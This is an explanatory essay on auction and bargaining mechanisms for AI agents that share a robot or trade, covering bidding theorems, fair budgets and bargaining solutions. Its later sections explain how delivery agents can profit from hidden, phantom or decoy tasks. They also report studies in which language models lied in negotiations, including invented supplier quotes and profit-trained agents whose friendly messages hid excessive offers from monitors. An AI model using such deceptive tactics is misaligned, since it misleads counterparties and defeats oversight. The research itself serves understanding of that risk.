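These policies have no budgets. Instead, training subtracts a penalty from a policy's reward, equal to its bid times a constant ρ. Under the Winner-Pays rule only the winner bears the penalty, and under All-Pay every bidder does. What a policy should be willing to pay depends on its control gain,

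G = (value if it wins control) − (value if it loses),

where the second term assumes that the least helpful rival takes control. If two cats sit side by side, each policy has a small control gain, because the robot will come closer to its cat whichever policy wins.

Shabadi and Mallik proved that under Winner-Pays, the policy with the largest control gain wins in any equilibrium where the policies don't bid at random. The theorem requires that the penalty for the highest allowed bid exceed every policy's gain and that the largest gain exceed the next largest by more than ρ. For example, suppose ρ is 0.5 and the two largest gains are 8 and 5. The policy with a gain of 5 would never accept a penalty above 5, so it would bid at most 10. If it won with that bid, the other policy could bid 11 instead, incur a penalty of 5.5, and still be 2.5 better off than without control, so the policy with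 the smaller gain can't win in equilibrium.

Under All-Pay, with at least three policies and no ties for first or second place, the only equilibrium involves random bids. The policy with the largest gain then wins with probability

1 − G₂ / (2G₁),

where G₁ and G₂ are the two largest gains. With gains of 8 and 5, this is about 69%. If the gains are almost equal, it is close to 50%, but then it also matters less who wins.

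Both theorems cover a single auction, and picking the most urgent objective each time doesn't always produce the best path. If one cat in a far corner is about to give up and several others are waiting in the opposite corner, the robot may go to the single cat and miss the group. Shabadi and Mallik acknowledge this and suggest adding some form of majority vote.

They tested the method on the cat shelter and two Atari games in which the player shoots down enemy ships, with one policy for each ship. The shelter score is the number of requests served minus the number that expired. All scores are averages over 10 training runs.

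| Method | Cat shelter | Assault | Air Raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction, All-Pay | 72.5 | 577 | 3,870 |
| Auction, Winner-Pays | 49.4 | 556 | 3,903 |
| Separate policies, learned urgency scores | −10.3 | 311 | 2,438 |
| One policy for everything | −14.2 | 359 | 3,549 |

The single policy's shelter score is the best of three versions. In Air Raid, its results varied so much between runs that the auction's lead over it is not very convincing. The other leads are large. Part of the improvement probably came from splitting up the task, since a policy learns more easily when only one target affects its reward. The method with learned urgency scores also splits up the task and did much worse, but it uses a different learning algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of bidding.

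The auction kept working with up to 14 cats, although the policies had trained with only eight. When the researchers removed the penalty, all the policies overbid and performance dropped. Too large a penalty discouraged them from bidding at all.

The theorem doesn't fully explain these scores. In the shelter, the highest bid was 6 and ρ was 0.1, so the penalty for winning control was at most 0.6. The reward was 50 for reaching a cat in time and −50 for missing it. The theorem requires the maximum penalty to exceed any gain from control, so it doesn't apply when control is worth more than 0.6 to some policy. Two policies with urgent requests could then both bid 6, and the winner would be random.

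A larger obstacle to using this method between companies is that the penalty affects a policy only while it is learning. If Birch added a policy it had trained without the penalty, that policy could bid 6 every time and nothing would stop it. A fixed budget limits every policy, however its owner trained it.

### More than two bidders

With two policies, Alder's budget determines its opponent's, because the total is fixed. This is no longer true with three, and *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games; Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity* (Avni and Murra, 2026) shows why that matters. In its games, budgets and bids are whole coins, and the winner divides its payment equally among the others.

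In one example, Alder has 3 of 11 coins, wins any ties, and needs to win at least one of two auctions. Birch and Cedar work together to stop it.

- If Birch and Cedar have 4 coins each, Birch bids all 4 and wins. Alder and Cedar receive 2 each, which gives Alder 5 and Cedar 6. Cedar then bids 6 and wins the second auction.
- If Birch has all 8 coins, it can win the first auction by bidding 4. That leaves Birch with 4, Cedar with 2 and Alder with 5, so Alder wins the second auction.

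Alder has 3 coins in both cases, so no single threshold determines whether that is enough. An equal split of the rivals' money defeats Alder because, when Birch pays for the first auction, half the payment goes to Birch's ally, who uses it in the second.

Avni and Murra proved that if a fixed order settles ties at each position, one side always has a winning strategy, no matter how the players are divided into two sides. They also proved that policies with separate objectives always have an equilibrium in which nobody bids at random, but their proof has the other players abandon their own objectives to punish anyone who departs from it. Finding out which side can win is much harder than with two players. The problem is PSPACE-hard, so researchers believe no method can solve it quickly in every case.

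### Money or issued budgets

Someone has to decide what the policies bid with. If they bid with real money, a richer company can buy control, as it can under VCG. Suppose Alder puts in $400 and Birch $600, as in the corridor example, so each company's share of the total is above its threshold. If Birch adds another $400, Alder's share falls from 40% to 29%. Alder needs more than a third, so it loses its guarantee without having spent anything.

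Real money also changes the policies' incentives. The threshold theory assumes that leftover money is worthless, but a company could keep any money its policy received. The company might then enter a policy with no real objective just to collect payments from policies that need control.

An operator can instead issue a currency that works only inside the mechanism. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose doing this on a much larger scale, giving every user the same amount of an agent currency, which their AI agents would spend on shared resources such as computing power. In one of their examples, two agents want to book the same accommodation for the same date. One agent pays the other to give way, and the other spends the payment on a request that matters more to its user.

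Agents that can spend the currency elsewhere have a reason not to overbid, even at the last step of a task. But if users can exchange it for ordinary money, wealthy users can buy more. Tomašev and colleagues don't rule out an exchange, but they want regulation to stop it from defeating the currency's purpose. They argue for this design but report no experiments.

### Whether equal budgets are fair

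The idea of equal budgets comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined people with equal purchasing power bidding for resources. The result passes his envy test if nobody prefers someone else's purchases and remaining money to their own. Tomašev and colleagues hope equal budgets would also offset differences in the agents' abilities.

The test works well for goods that people can divide, but it is of little use for a single shared outcome. Alder and Birch both receive the same robot path, so neither can envy the other's. If leftover currency is worthless, every path passes the test, including one that meets all of Alder's objectives and none of Birch's.

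Thresholds provide a stricter test, and equal budgets can fail it. Avni and colleagues planned routes across a grid for a robot that had to visit two targets. They tried four locations for the red target and kept the blue one fixed:

| Red threshold | Blue threshold | Total | Can both be certain of success? | With half the money each? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.875 | Yes | No |
| 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.75 | Yes | No |
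| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.875 | Yes | No |
| 0.875 | 0.125 | 1 | No | No |

In the first three cases, a split of 0.80 and 0.20 would guarantee both objectives. Equal budgets would give the blue policy four times what it needs and leave the red one without a guarantee. The red policy might still succeed, since the blue one has no reason to obstruct it, but its success would depend on how the blue policy behaves.

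A company can have an expensive objective without choosing one, because the threshold also depends on where the robot starts and where the obstacles are. Its shelf may happen to be in a distant corner, for example. A defender of equal budgets could argue that nobody owes a company extra money for choosing an expensive goal, but that is reasonable only if the company really had a choice.

Setting budgets according to need would let companies gain by overstating their needs. Birch could name a more distant target, receive a larger budget, and use the extra money to win auctions for its real target. An operator could check some objectives against delivery orders or other records, but not all of them.

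Budgets can also be based on what each party is entitled to, such as its share of the robot's purchase price. *Share-Based Fairness for Arbitrary Entitlements* (2024) uses such budgets to divide goods. These budgets don't always protect a bidder either. *Fair Share Allocations for Almost All Agents* (2026) proves that, in a version where the winner can buy several goods at once, rivals can sometimes keep a bidder from getting her fair share, however well she bids.

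Starting budgets matter much less if the decisions never end. Almagor and colleagues describe a librarian who has to choose a newspaper every week for two students with different tastes. In such repeated games, the long-run average that a policy can guarantee doesn't depend on its starting budget, provided the system can always get from any position to any other. Even a policy with 1% of the money can eventually do as well as one with half, because a richer opponent has to pay it for every bid it loses. This guarantee applies only to the long run, so it is little help to a company that needs the robot today.

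Equal budgets also don't make the policies equally good at bidding. In the corridor, Alder lost a winning position by overbidding once. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that more capable agents may bid more effectively, and that people without agents would have no say.

### Harms that nobody bids to prevent

The guarantees cover only the policies' own objectives. If the robot's quickest route to Alder's target runs through a busy walkway, and neither company's objective includes pedestrian safety, both policies can succeed while the robot injures someone. This can happen even when the auction works as designed, because pedestrians have no budget to bid with.

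Adding a safety policy with its own budget may not solve this, as *Generalized Bidding Games* (Asadi, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) explains. If the robot can get from any position to any other, no budget short of all the money can guarantee that it never reaches a dangerous one. Every time the safety policy wins an auction, it pays its opponent, which can save up until it can outbid the safety policy for long enough to move the robot there.

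Asadi and colleagues suggest giving one policy permanent control of certain positions, with no bidding there. In their example, any budget above one half is then enough to stay safe. Choosing the fewest positions that achieve a given threshold is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, but they report that software solves it efficiently in practice.

A designer can also remove dangerous moves before the auction starts, or add a shield, a program that checks each proposed action and overrides unsafe ones. Either seems better than making a safety policy bid for control, since the walkway is just as dangerous when Alder has an urgent delivery. Both methods still require someone to anticipate the danger to pedestrians.

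## Delivery agents that hide or invent tasks in a negotiation

If budgets depended on need, a company sharing the robot could gain by naming a more distant target than its real one. An agent can also gain by claiming false tasks when there are no bids or payments. Zlotkin and Rosenschein showed this in *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains* (1989) with an example of two postmen, which they developed further in several papers and in their book *Rules of Encounter* (1994).

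The postmen start at the same post office, and each must deliver its own letters and walk back. Walking a metre takes one unit of effort and carrying letters takes none, so the two can save effort by swapping letters before they set out. Suppose one postman is Alder's agent and the other is Birch's. Both know the map, but each sees only its own letters.

The single outcome is a joint plan that assigns every letter to one of the two agents. If they can't agree on a plan, each delivers its own letters, which is the disagreement point. Let c(T) be the length of the shortest round trip that delivers the letters in T. An agent that arrives with letters Tᵢ and leaves with letters Dᵢ gains the walking it saves:

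uᵢ = c(Tᵢ) − c(Dᵢ).

### The Nash bargaining solution

Suppose the agents have narrowed their options down to three plans:

| Plan | Alder saves | Birch saves | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Y | 5 | 3 | 8 | 15 |
| Z | 2 | 5 | 7 | 10 |

Plan X is efficient, but Alder has no money to compensate Birch for accepting a saving of 1. The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash published in 1950, is the outcome with the highest product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Here, that outcome is plan Y.

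Nash started from five conditions, or axioms, that a fair solution should meet. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, list them as follows:

- Individual rationality: neither party does worse than at the disagreement point.
- Pareto optimality: no other outcome would help one party without hurting the other.
- Symmetry: parties in identical positions get the same.
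- Invariance to units: if Alder measured its savings in feet instead of metres, every product would grow by the same factor and plan Y would still win.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if plan Z became impossible, the choice would still be plan Y.

The product rule is the only one that meets all five if the possible results form a continuous range. For example, if two agents divide $100 and get nothing without a deal, each receives $50, because x(100 − x) is highest when x is 50. Plans for delivering letters don't form a continuous range, so Zlotkin and Rosenschein use the rule as a reasonable standard without claiming that it is the only fair one. Under the product rule, an agent can also gain by threatening to worsen what the other would get without a deal.

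### Reaching the plan by concessions

If both agents know all the letters, they can reach this plan through the monotonic concession protocol, which works in rounds:

1. Both agents propose a plan at the same time, choosing only from plans that are individually rational and Pareto optimal.
2. If one agent's proposal gives the other at least what the other asked for, that proposal becomes the deal. If both proposals do so, the one with the higher product wins, and a coin toss settles a tie.
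3. Otherwise, each agent either repeats its proposal or concedes something in the next round. It can't demand more than before.
4. If neither agent concedes, the talks end at the disagreement point.

Agents that haggle over a price often take turns making offers instead.

The protocol leaves open which agent should concede. The economist Frederik Zeuthen's answer was to compare what each agent would lose by accepting the other's proposal with what it would lose if the talks failed:

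riskᵢ = (uᵢ(own proposal) − uᵢ(other's proposal)) / uᵢ(own proposal).

This is the highest probability of a breakdown that the agent would rationally accept in order to hold out for its own proposal. Under the Zeuthen strategy, each agent starts with the plan that is worst for the other. The agent with the lower risk figure then concedes, giving up just enough that the other must make the next concession. If the figures are equal, both concede. With the three plans above, the talks go like this:

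| Round | Alder's proposal | Birch's proposal | Alder's risk | Birch's risk | Who concedes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Z | 0.78 | 0.80 | Alder |
| 2 | Y | Z | 0.60 | 0.40 | Birch |
| 3 | Y | Y | – | – | Nobody, they agree |

The talks end at the plan with the highest product because of how the two risk figures compare. If Alder proposes a and Birch proposes b, a little algebra shows that Alder's risk is lower exactly when

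u_A(a) · u_B(a) < u_A(b) · u_B(b).

The agent whose proposal has the lower product therefore has to move. In round 1, Alder's plan has a product of 9 and Birch's has a product of 10, so Alder moves. In round 2, Alder's product is 15 and Birch's is 10, so Birch moves. An agent that proposes the plan with the highest product never has to move from it.

In the last round, an agent can sometimes gain by departing from the strategy. Suppose both agents have letters for the same two addresses, which lie on separate roads 2 metres and 1 metre from the post office. A round trip to both takes 6 metres. If the agents split the work, the one with the near address saves 4 metres and the other saves 2. Each asks for the near address, their risk figures are equal, and the strategy has both concede. A coin toss then decides, so each expects to save 3 metres. But an agent that knows the other will concede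 can refuse to do so and save 4.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein fix this by having both agents choose at random in the last round. In this example, each would concede with probability 2/3, and neither could do better by changing its strategy. But one time in nine neither concedes and the talks fail, so each expects to save only about 2.67. The problem disappears if the agents can propose lotteries between plans from the start.

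### A hidden letter

When the agents can't see each other's letters, each can announce its own before the negotiation begins. They then negotiate as if the announcements were true, so an agent can lie about which letters it has.

In one published example, the addresses lie on a circular road 8 metres long. Birch's agent has a letter for the address opposite the post office. Alder's agent has two letters, one for an address 1 metre from the post office and the other for an address 3 metres away in the opposite direction. Each agent would have to walk 8 metres to deliver its own letters, but a single lap of the road would deliver all three. If both agents announce their letters honestly, a coin toss decides who walks the lap, and each expects to save 4 metres.

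Suppose Alder's agent hides the letter for the nearest address. It now seems to need to walk only 6 metres to deliver its mail, so it can't be expected to agree to walk a lap of 8. The only deal left that saves anything has Birch's agent walk the lap and deliver Alder's other letter on the way. Alder's agent then walks 2 metres to deliver the hidden letter and saves 6 instead of 4. Birch saves nothing, and the total saving falls from 8 to 6. Birch's agent can't discover the lie during the negotiation, because the hidden letter never comes up.

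Alder's agent benefits from lying because one agent has to walk the whole lap. A lottery can divide the burden more finely, much as payments do in VCG. If Alder's agent walks the lap with probability p, it seems to save 6 − 8p metres on average, while Birch's agent saves 8p. The product of these savings is highest when they are equal, so p is 3/8. But Alder's agent still has to deliver the hidden letter when it doesn't walk the lap. It therefore walks 3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4.25 metres on average and saves 3.75, less than the 4 it would have saved by being honest.

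### Phantom letters and decoys

An agent can also announce a phantom letter, one that doesn't exist. In the example with two addresses, Alder's agent could claim a third letter for an address 3 metres beyond the near one on the same road. Birch's agent would refuse to go there, because the 8-metre round trip is longer than the 6 metres it would walk alone. Alder's agent therefore gets that road, including the near address, and Birch's agent gets the far address on the other road. Alder's agent delivers to the near address, turns back, and saves 4 metres instead of the 3 it could expect from the coin toss. Nobody checks whether it delivered the phantom letter, because that letter was supposedly its own.

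This lie backfires in an all-or-nothing lottery, where the loser delivers everything. Alder's agent seems to have the letters that take more work to deliver, so it has to accept a 3/4 chance of making the whole trip, and its expected saving falls to 1.5. If Birch's agent loses instead, it asks for a letter that Alder's agent can't produce.

A decoy avoids that problem. It is a false task that the agent can make real if necessary, for example by writing a letter on the spot. In the published example, delivering Alder's letters requires a 6-metre trip, delivering Birch's requires 4 metres, and delivering all of them together requires 7. If both agents are honest, an all-or-nothing lottery saves each an average of 1.5 metres. Alder's agent then adds a decoy for an address on its usual route. Its trip alone is still 6 metres, but the joint trip now seems to be 9, because the decoy's address isn't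 on the 7-metre route.

| | Honest | With the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Alder's agent makes the trip | 9/14 (64%) | 11/18 (61%) |
| Alder's real expected saving | 1.5 | 1.72 |
| Birch's real expected saving | 1.5 | 0.5 |

If Alder's agent has to make the trip, it throws the decoy letter away and walks 7 metres. If Birch's agent has to make the trip, it walks 9 metres, including a detour for the decoy, whose only purpose is to change the odds. Alder gains 0.22 and Birch loses 1.

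Alder's agent doesn't need to know where Birch's letters are going. Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that in an all-or-nothing lottery, an agent can construct a decoy that may help it and can't hurt it, as long as it knows its own letters cost more to deliver than the other agent's. A busy courier company might often be able to guess that its letters cost more.

### When honesty pays

Whether lying pays depends on how the costs of different tasks combine. Zlotkin and Rosenschein distinguish three increasingly strict conditions.

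- Subadditive: doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately, or c(X ∪ Y) ≤ c(X) + c(Y). The postmen's tasks always meet this condition, because they can make one round trip after the other.
- Concave: an additional task never adds more to the cost of a set than to the cost of a smaller set within it. The decoy example breaks this condition, because the false letter adds nothing to Alder's own trip but 2 metres to the joint trip. Deliveries on a map without loops meet it, and so do database queries that can reuse one another's results.
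- Modular: the cost of two sets together is the sum of their costs minus the cost of the tasks they share. An example is sending faxes, where each connection has a fixed price.

The table shows which lies can pay, assuming a heavy penalty for any lie that comes to light during the negotiation.

| Tasks | Fixed division of tasks | Any lottery | All-or-nothing lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | Hidden, phantom, decoy | Hidden, decoy | Decoy |
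| Concave | Hidden, phantom, decoy | Hidden | None |
| Modular | Hidden | Hidden | None |

A lottery doesn't always prevent an agent from profiting by hiding a task, because the agents may draw lots for two smaller bundles of work instead of giving one agent everything. Suppose six addresses each lie 1 metre from the post office on their own road. Alder and Birch each have letters for five of them, including four that they share. If both agents are honest, each expects to save 4 metres of travel. If Alder's agent hides its letter for one of the shared addresses, they could agree to a lottery in which one agent visits that address and one other, while the other agent visits the remaining four. Alder's agent gets the short trip with probability 3/4, and the hidden letter adds no distance to that trip because Birch's letter is going to the same address. Alder's agent therefore saves 4.5 metres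 on average. With the same lie in an all-or-nothing lottery, it would save about 3.83 metres.

*The case of the lying postman* also reports that hiding letters can benefit an agent when deals use lotteries, and that decoys can't do so on maps without loops. The guarantees depend on agents not interfering with each other. *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1991) reports that agents can also benefit from lying in a world of stacked blocks, where their goals can conflict.

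### Verification, penalties and lotteries

Verification works best against phantoms, because agents that have to show each other their letters cannot produce one that doesn't exist. Inspection can miss a hidden letter, which could be anywhere, and a decoy passes because it is a real letter. Alder and Birch could check each other's announcements against customers' orders, which would expose many decoys and some hidden letters, but each company would then learn who the other's customers are.

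Penalties can deter a lie only if somebody might discover it. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume an infinite penalty, which makes any lie with a chance of discovery irrational. In practice, a much smaller penalty may be enough. Suppose Alder's agent tried the decoy lie above but couldn't produce the letter. Birch's agent would discover the lie whenever it had to make the trip, which is 7/18 of the time. The lie gains 0.22, so a penalty equal to about 0.6 metres of walking would cancel the gain if the agents otherwise carried out the plan. A very large penalty would also punish honest mistakes, such as announcing an order that the customer had just cancelled, and could scare careful companies away from sharing deliveries.

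All-or-nothing lotteries require less checking for dishonesty, but they can waste time. In the example with two addresses, agents that split the work each finish after walking at most 4 metres, whereas one agent doing everything walks 6. If both companies must wait for all the letters to be delivered, they might prefer to divide the work even at the risk of some dishonesty. An agent with limited carrying capacity might also be unable to take all the letters.

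The loser of a lottery may also want to back out, because the deal is individually rational before the coin toss but not after it. In the decoy example, even with honest announcements, Birch's agent has to walk 7 metres if it loses, although it could deliver its own letters in 4. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that the agents can enforce the deal. Separate companies would probably need a contract and somebody they both trust to toss the coin.

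### Whether agents would notice the lies

In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic tested whether its Claude models could detect a lying source. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't see. It relied on reports from four scripted programs called scouts. Each scout reported on part of the situation, such as the speed of one route, and their reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decision. Nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable, but false reports would eventually contradict honest ones.

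Anthropic compared the agents with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averaged all the reports, and "learn who lies" ignored the liar as soon as contradictions with two other scouts revealed it. Newer models closed more of the gap between trusting everyone and detecting the liar perfectly. As the lying scout lied more often, the accuracy of Mythos 5's route choices stayed near 0.85, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell as low as 0.62.

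The postmen's lies would be harder to catch. The agents in the experiment had several sources describing the same world, but Alder's agent is the only source on what letters Alder has. A hidden letter contradicts nothing Birch's agent can observe, so better reasoning wouldn't reveal it. Repeated dealings might expose a lie if, for example, Alder's agent announced a letter for the same remote address every morning and nobody there ever received one. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's model rules this out by assuming that each negotiation stands alone, with no past or future. Anthropic likewise points out that current agents have no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to.

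Making agents more suspicious isn't a complete solution, because they also need to believe a lone source when it is right. In another Anthropic experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were split among individual members. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

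Negotiators can lie about their preferences as well as their tasks. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) describes two countries negotiating over a shared river. The researchers told the model playing Country A to deceive. Its real priority was irrigation, but it claimed to care most about hydropower, which was Country B's priority. Such a claim can make a later concession on hydropower look like a large sacrifice, so it works somewhat like a phantom letter. The conversation scored fairly low on standard measures of deception because Country A worded its claims cautiously and never openly contradicted itself. But it scored 0.72, which the researchers count as largely deceptive, on a measure of how far Country B's beliefs had moved from the truth. Country B couldn't calculate that score itself, because it didn't know Country A's real priorities.

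Software that infers the other side's preferences could make such a lie more effective. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) presents a method that estimates what each party wants from both the proposals and the conversation. It is more accurate than methods that use only the numbers, but it assumes that everyone speaks sincerely, so it would treat a bluff as evidence of what the bluffer wants.

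### How often language models lie when they negotiate

Language models also lie in negotiations without being told to. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated businesses, reported that Claude Opus 5 invented quotes from competitors while negotiating with suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. An invented quote makes the agent's disagreement point look better than it is. The hidden letter on the circular road did the same by making the walk alone look shorter.

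*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui et al., 2026) measured lying on a larger scale. Thirteen models negotiated against one another in scenarios from business-school courses, including a job offer, a price for a service and a licensing agreement. Another language model judged whether the negotiators lied, without being told which models they were. The researchers checked its judgments against those of people and other models.

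| Model | Lie rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.7% |
| Grok 4 | 11.3% |

Lying was often more common when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lying rate rose from 23.3% in negotiations over several issues to 50.4% in those over price alone, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high's rose from 6.4% to 46.8%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent negotiating only over price has little to persuade with besides claims about costs, urgency or other offers, which are hard to check.

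Lying was correlated with a slightly larger share of the joint gain, about 3 percentage points more for always lying than for never lying. The lies may not have caused the larger share. Grok 4 also did well while lying much less than the other three models.

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, found that lying brought no visible advantage. They had five models bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap, each against a copy of itself. In some trials, one side knew both sides' price limits, while the other knew only its own limit and the range containing its opponent's. A judge model scored honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for helping the other side even at one's own expense, with 2 for withholding information without misleading anyone. All five models averaged between 1.1 and 1.4, mostly making misleading claims and seldom telling outright lies. The less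 informed side was slightly too trusting, scoring between 2.25 and 2.69 on a credulity scale where 2 means weighing claims critically.

Even so, the side with less information got the better deals. When two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 bargained and only the seller knew both limits, the buyer took about 70% of the available gain. The better-informed sides conceded ground to their opponents' ambitious offers, and their misleading claims weren't convincing enough to make up for it. The study doesn't show how much worse they would have done if they had been honest.

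False claims can also prevent deals that would help both sides. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) presents one conversation as an example of a false cost claim. In it, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller rejected a GPT-5.1 buyer's final offer of 26, so both gained nothing from a deal that would have earned the seller 3.6 and the buyer 0.6.

Training for profit can make agents less honest. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen model only for the money it made, it got better prices, but its honesty score fell by 0.35 points when trained as a buyer and by up to 0.72 as a seller. One version of the trained seller pushed the average price above the most the buyer should have paid. When the researchers trained one model against itself, it closed fewer deals, and the total gain fell by up to 14% of what was available. In the conversations they examined, that model's messages stayed bland and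 friendly while its offers went past the other side's limit, so a monitor that read only the messages would have missed the problem.

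## Buyer and seller agents haggling over one price

Bluffing can stop two agents from agreeing on a price that would suit both. More honest or more skilful agents would avoid some of these failures, but not all. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that if a buyer and a seller each keep their limit private, they must sometimes miss a good deal, whatever procedure they use.

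Suppose Alder owns a used label printer that Birch wants to buy. Alder's cost c is the least it would accept, and Birch's value v is the most it would pay. Economists call these limits reservation prices. The printer should change hands whenever v is higher than c. The single outcome is either a sale at one price that both companies must accept, or no sale.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

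The theorem covers one seller, one buyer and one indivisible item. Each party knows its own limit and treats the other's as a random draw from a known range. The draws are independent, every figure within each range is possible, and the ranges overlap, so a deal that benefits both may or may not exist. A party's utility is its value minus its payment, as in the basic model. Under these conditions, no mechanism can be efficient, individually rational and budget balanced and also have an equilibrium in which both parties report honestly. Individual rationality here means that a party doesn't expect to lose by taking part, even once it knows its own limit.

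A simple case shows why. Let both limits be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, in hundreds of dollars, and suppose that some mechanism is efficient. A buyer with value v then gets the printer whenever the seller's cost is lower, which happens with probability v. If this buyer understated its value by a small amount ε, it would get what an honest buyer with the lower value gets, plus ε each time it received the printer. Honesty has to pay at least as well. The buyer's expected gain must therefore rise with its value, at a rate equal to its chance of trading, which means that it must expect at least

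∫₀ᵛ t dt = v²/2.

The buyer's minimum expected gain averages 1/6 over all possible buyers. By the same reasoning, a seller with cost c must expect to gain at least (1 − c)²/2, which also averages 1/6. Together the parties must expect 1/3 on average. But efficient trade creates an average gain of only 1/6, because v exceeds c half the time, and by an average of 1/3 when it does. An outsider would have to contribute the missing 1/6, or about $17 for every pair that bargains.

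A designer therefore has to give something up. VCG doesn't balance the budget, because Birch pays Alder's cost while Alder receives Birch's value. The expected externality mechanism balances the budget but leaves some parties expecting a loss. A fixed price isn't always efficient. Allowing the agents to lie doesn't help, because by the revelation principle an honest mechanism can produce the same results as any equilibrium with lies.

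The impossibility result depends on its conditions. If Alder's cost were certain to be below $50 and Birch's value certain to be above it, a fixed price of $50 would have all four properties. Myerson and Satterthwaite also describe a case in which the ranges overlap, but the seller's cost can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's value can only be 0 or 3. A price of 2 then produces every good trade. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, instead drop the condition that utility is value minus payment. If people value the item more when they are richer, efficient trade is sometimes possible without outside money.

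### Sealed bids with the price halfway between

The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a procedure in which the seller names an ask and the buyer names a bid at the same time. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the average of the two. Otherwise the seller keeps the item.

Let both limits again be uniform between 0 and 1, and suppose that each party's offer rises in a straight line with its limit. The asks are then spread evenly above some lowest ask L, and the bids are spread evenly below some highest bid H. A buyer that bids b trades with every ask from L to b, so its expected gain is proportional to

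∫ (v − (a + b)/2) da, from a = L to a = b.

Raising the bid slightly wins a few more trades but also raises the price of every other trade by half the increase. The two effects cancel when v − 3b/2 + L/2 = 0, so the best bid is

b = (2/3)v + L/3.

The same calculation for the seller gives an ask of (2/3)c + H/3. The lowest ask comes from a seller with no costs, so L = H/3. The highest bid comes from a buyer with a value of 1, so H = 2/3 + L/3. Solving these two equations gives L = 1/4 and H = 3/4, and the strategies are

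ask = (2/3)c + 1/4 and bid = (2/3)v + 1/12.

The bid reaches the ask only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. If Alder's cost is $40 and Birch's value is $60, Alder asks about $52 and Birch bids about $48, so they don't trade and miss a joint gain of $20. If Birch's value is $70 instead, Birch bids $55 and they trade at about $53.

The parties miss the least valuable 44% of the trades that would help both. Their average gain per negotiation is 9/64, compared with 1/6 under efficient trade, so they realise about 84% (27/32) of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no mechanism does better here unless it uses outside money or forces someone to participate. They showed that under any mechanism that does neither, the buyer's value must exceed the seller's cost by at least 1/2 on average among completed trades. The average under efficient trade is only 1/3. Leaving out every trade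 worth less than 1/4 raises it to exactly 1/2.

The table compares this result with some alternatives.

| Mechanism | When the parties trade | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient, with an outside subsidy | v above c | 100% |
| Sealed bids, price halfway | v at least 1/4 above c | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | c below 1/2 and v above 1/2 | 75% |
| Broker that maximises its own profit | v at least 1/2 above c | 50% |

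The broker keeps half of the remaining gains, which shows the risk of letting a profit-seeking platform write the rules for agents that can trade only through it.

The 84% also depends on both agents playing this equilibrium. In another, every buyer and seller willing to trade at 1/2 names exactly 1/2, so the sealed bids do no better than a fixed price. Two agents from different developers might not expect the same equilibrium.

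### Alternating offers and the value of patience

Haggling usually goes back and forth. In a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two parties both know how much a deal is worth and take turns proposing how to divide the gain, which shrinks with every round of delay. Let δ_A be the fraction of its gain that Alder keeps if it has to wait one round, and δ_B the same for Birch. If Birch can secure a share x_B when it is the one proposing, it will accept anything worth at least δ_B x_B now. When Alder proposes, it therefore keeps

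x_A = 1 − δ_B x_B.

By the same reasoning, x_B = 1 − δ_A x_A. Solving the two equations gives

x_A = (1 − δ_B) / (1 − δ_A δ_B).

| Alder's loss per round of delay | Birch's loss per round of delay | Alder's share if it proposes first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 53% |
| 10% | 20% | 71% |
| 20% | 10% | 36% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |

The more patient party gets a larger share, and going first helps a little. If both are equally patient and the rounds are short, the split is almost even, as in the Nash bargaining solution. The parties agree on the first offer because each can work out what would happen if it refused.

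They can't do this when the limits are private. An agent can then show its limit by waiting, because a seller that would barely profit from a sale loses little by delaying it. But the delay reduces the gain from the sale. The theorem still applies, since it covers every procedure.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient buyers paid lower prices. The patience in Rubinstein's model comes mostly from the principal's situation, so an AI agent isn't necessarily patient just because it can exchange offers all night for little money. If Birch can't ship orders until it has a printer, its agent needs a quick deal too, and a clever counterpart may get it to reveal this.

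### What won the 2026 round robin

In April 2026, Bergemann and colleagues also published the results of a tournament among five leading models from the previous year. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 product listings, which made 15,000 negotiations. The buyer's limit was above the seller's in 400 of the listings, and in the other 200 no price could suit both, so the right result was no deal.

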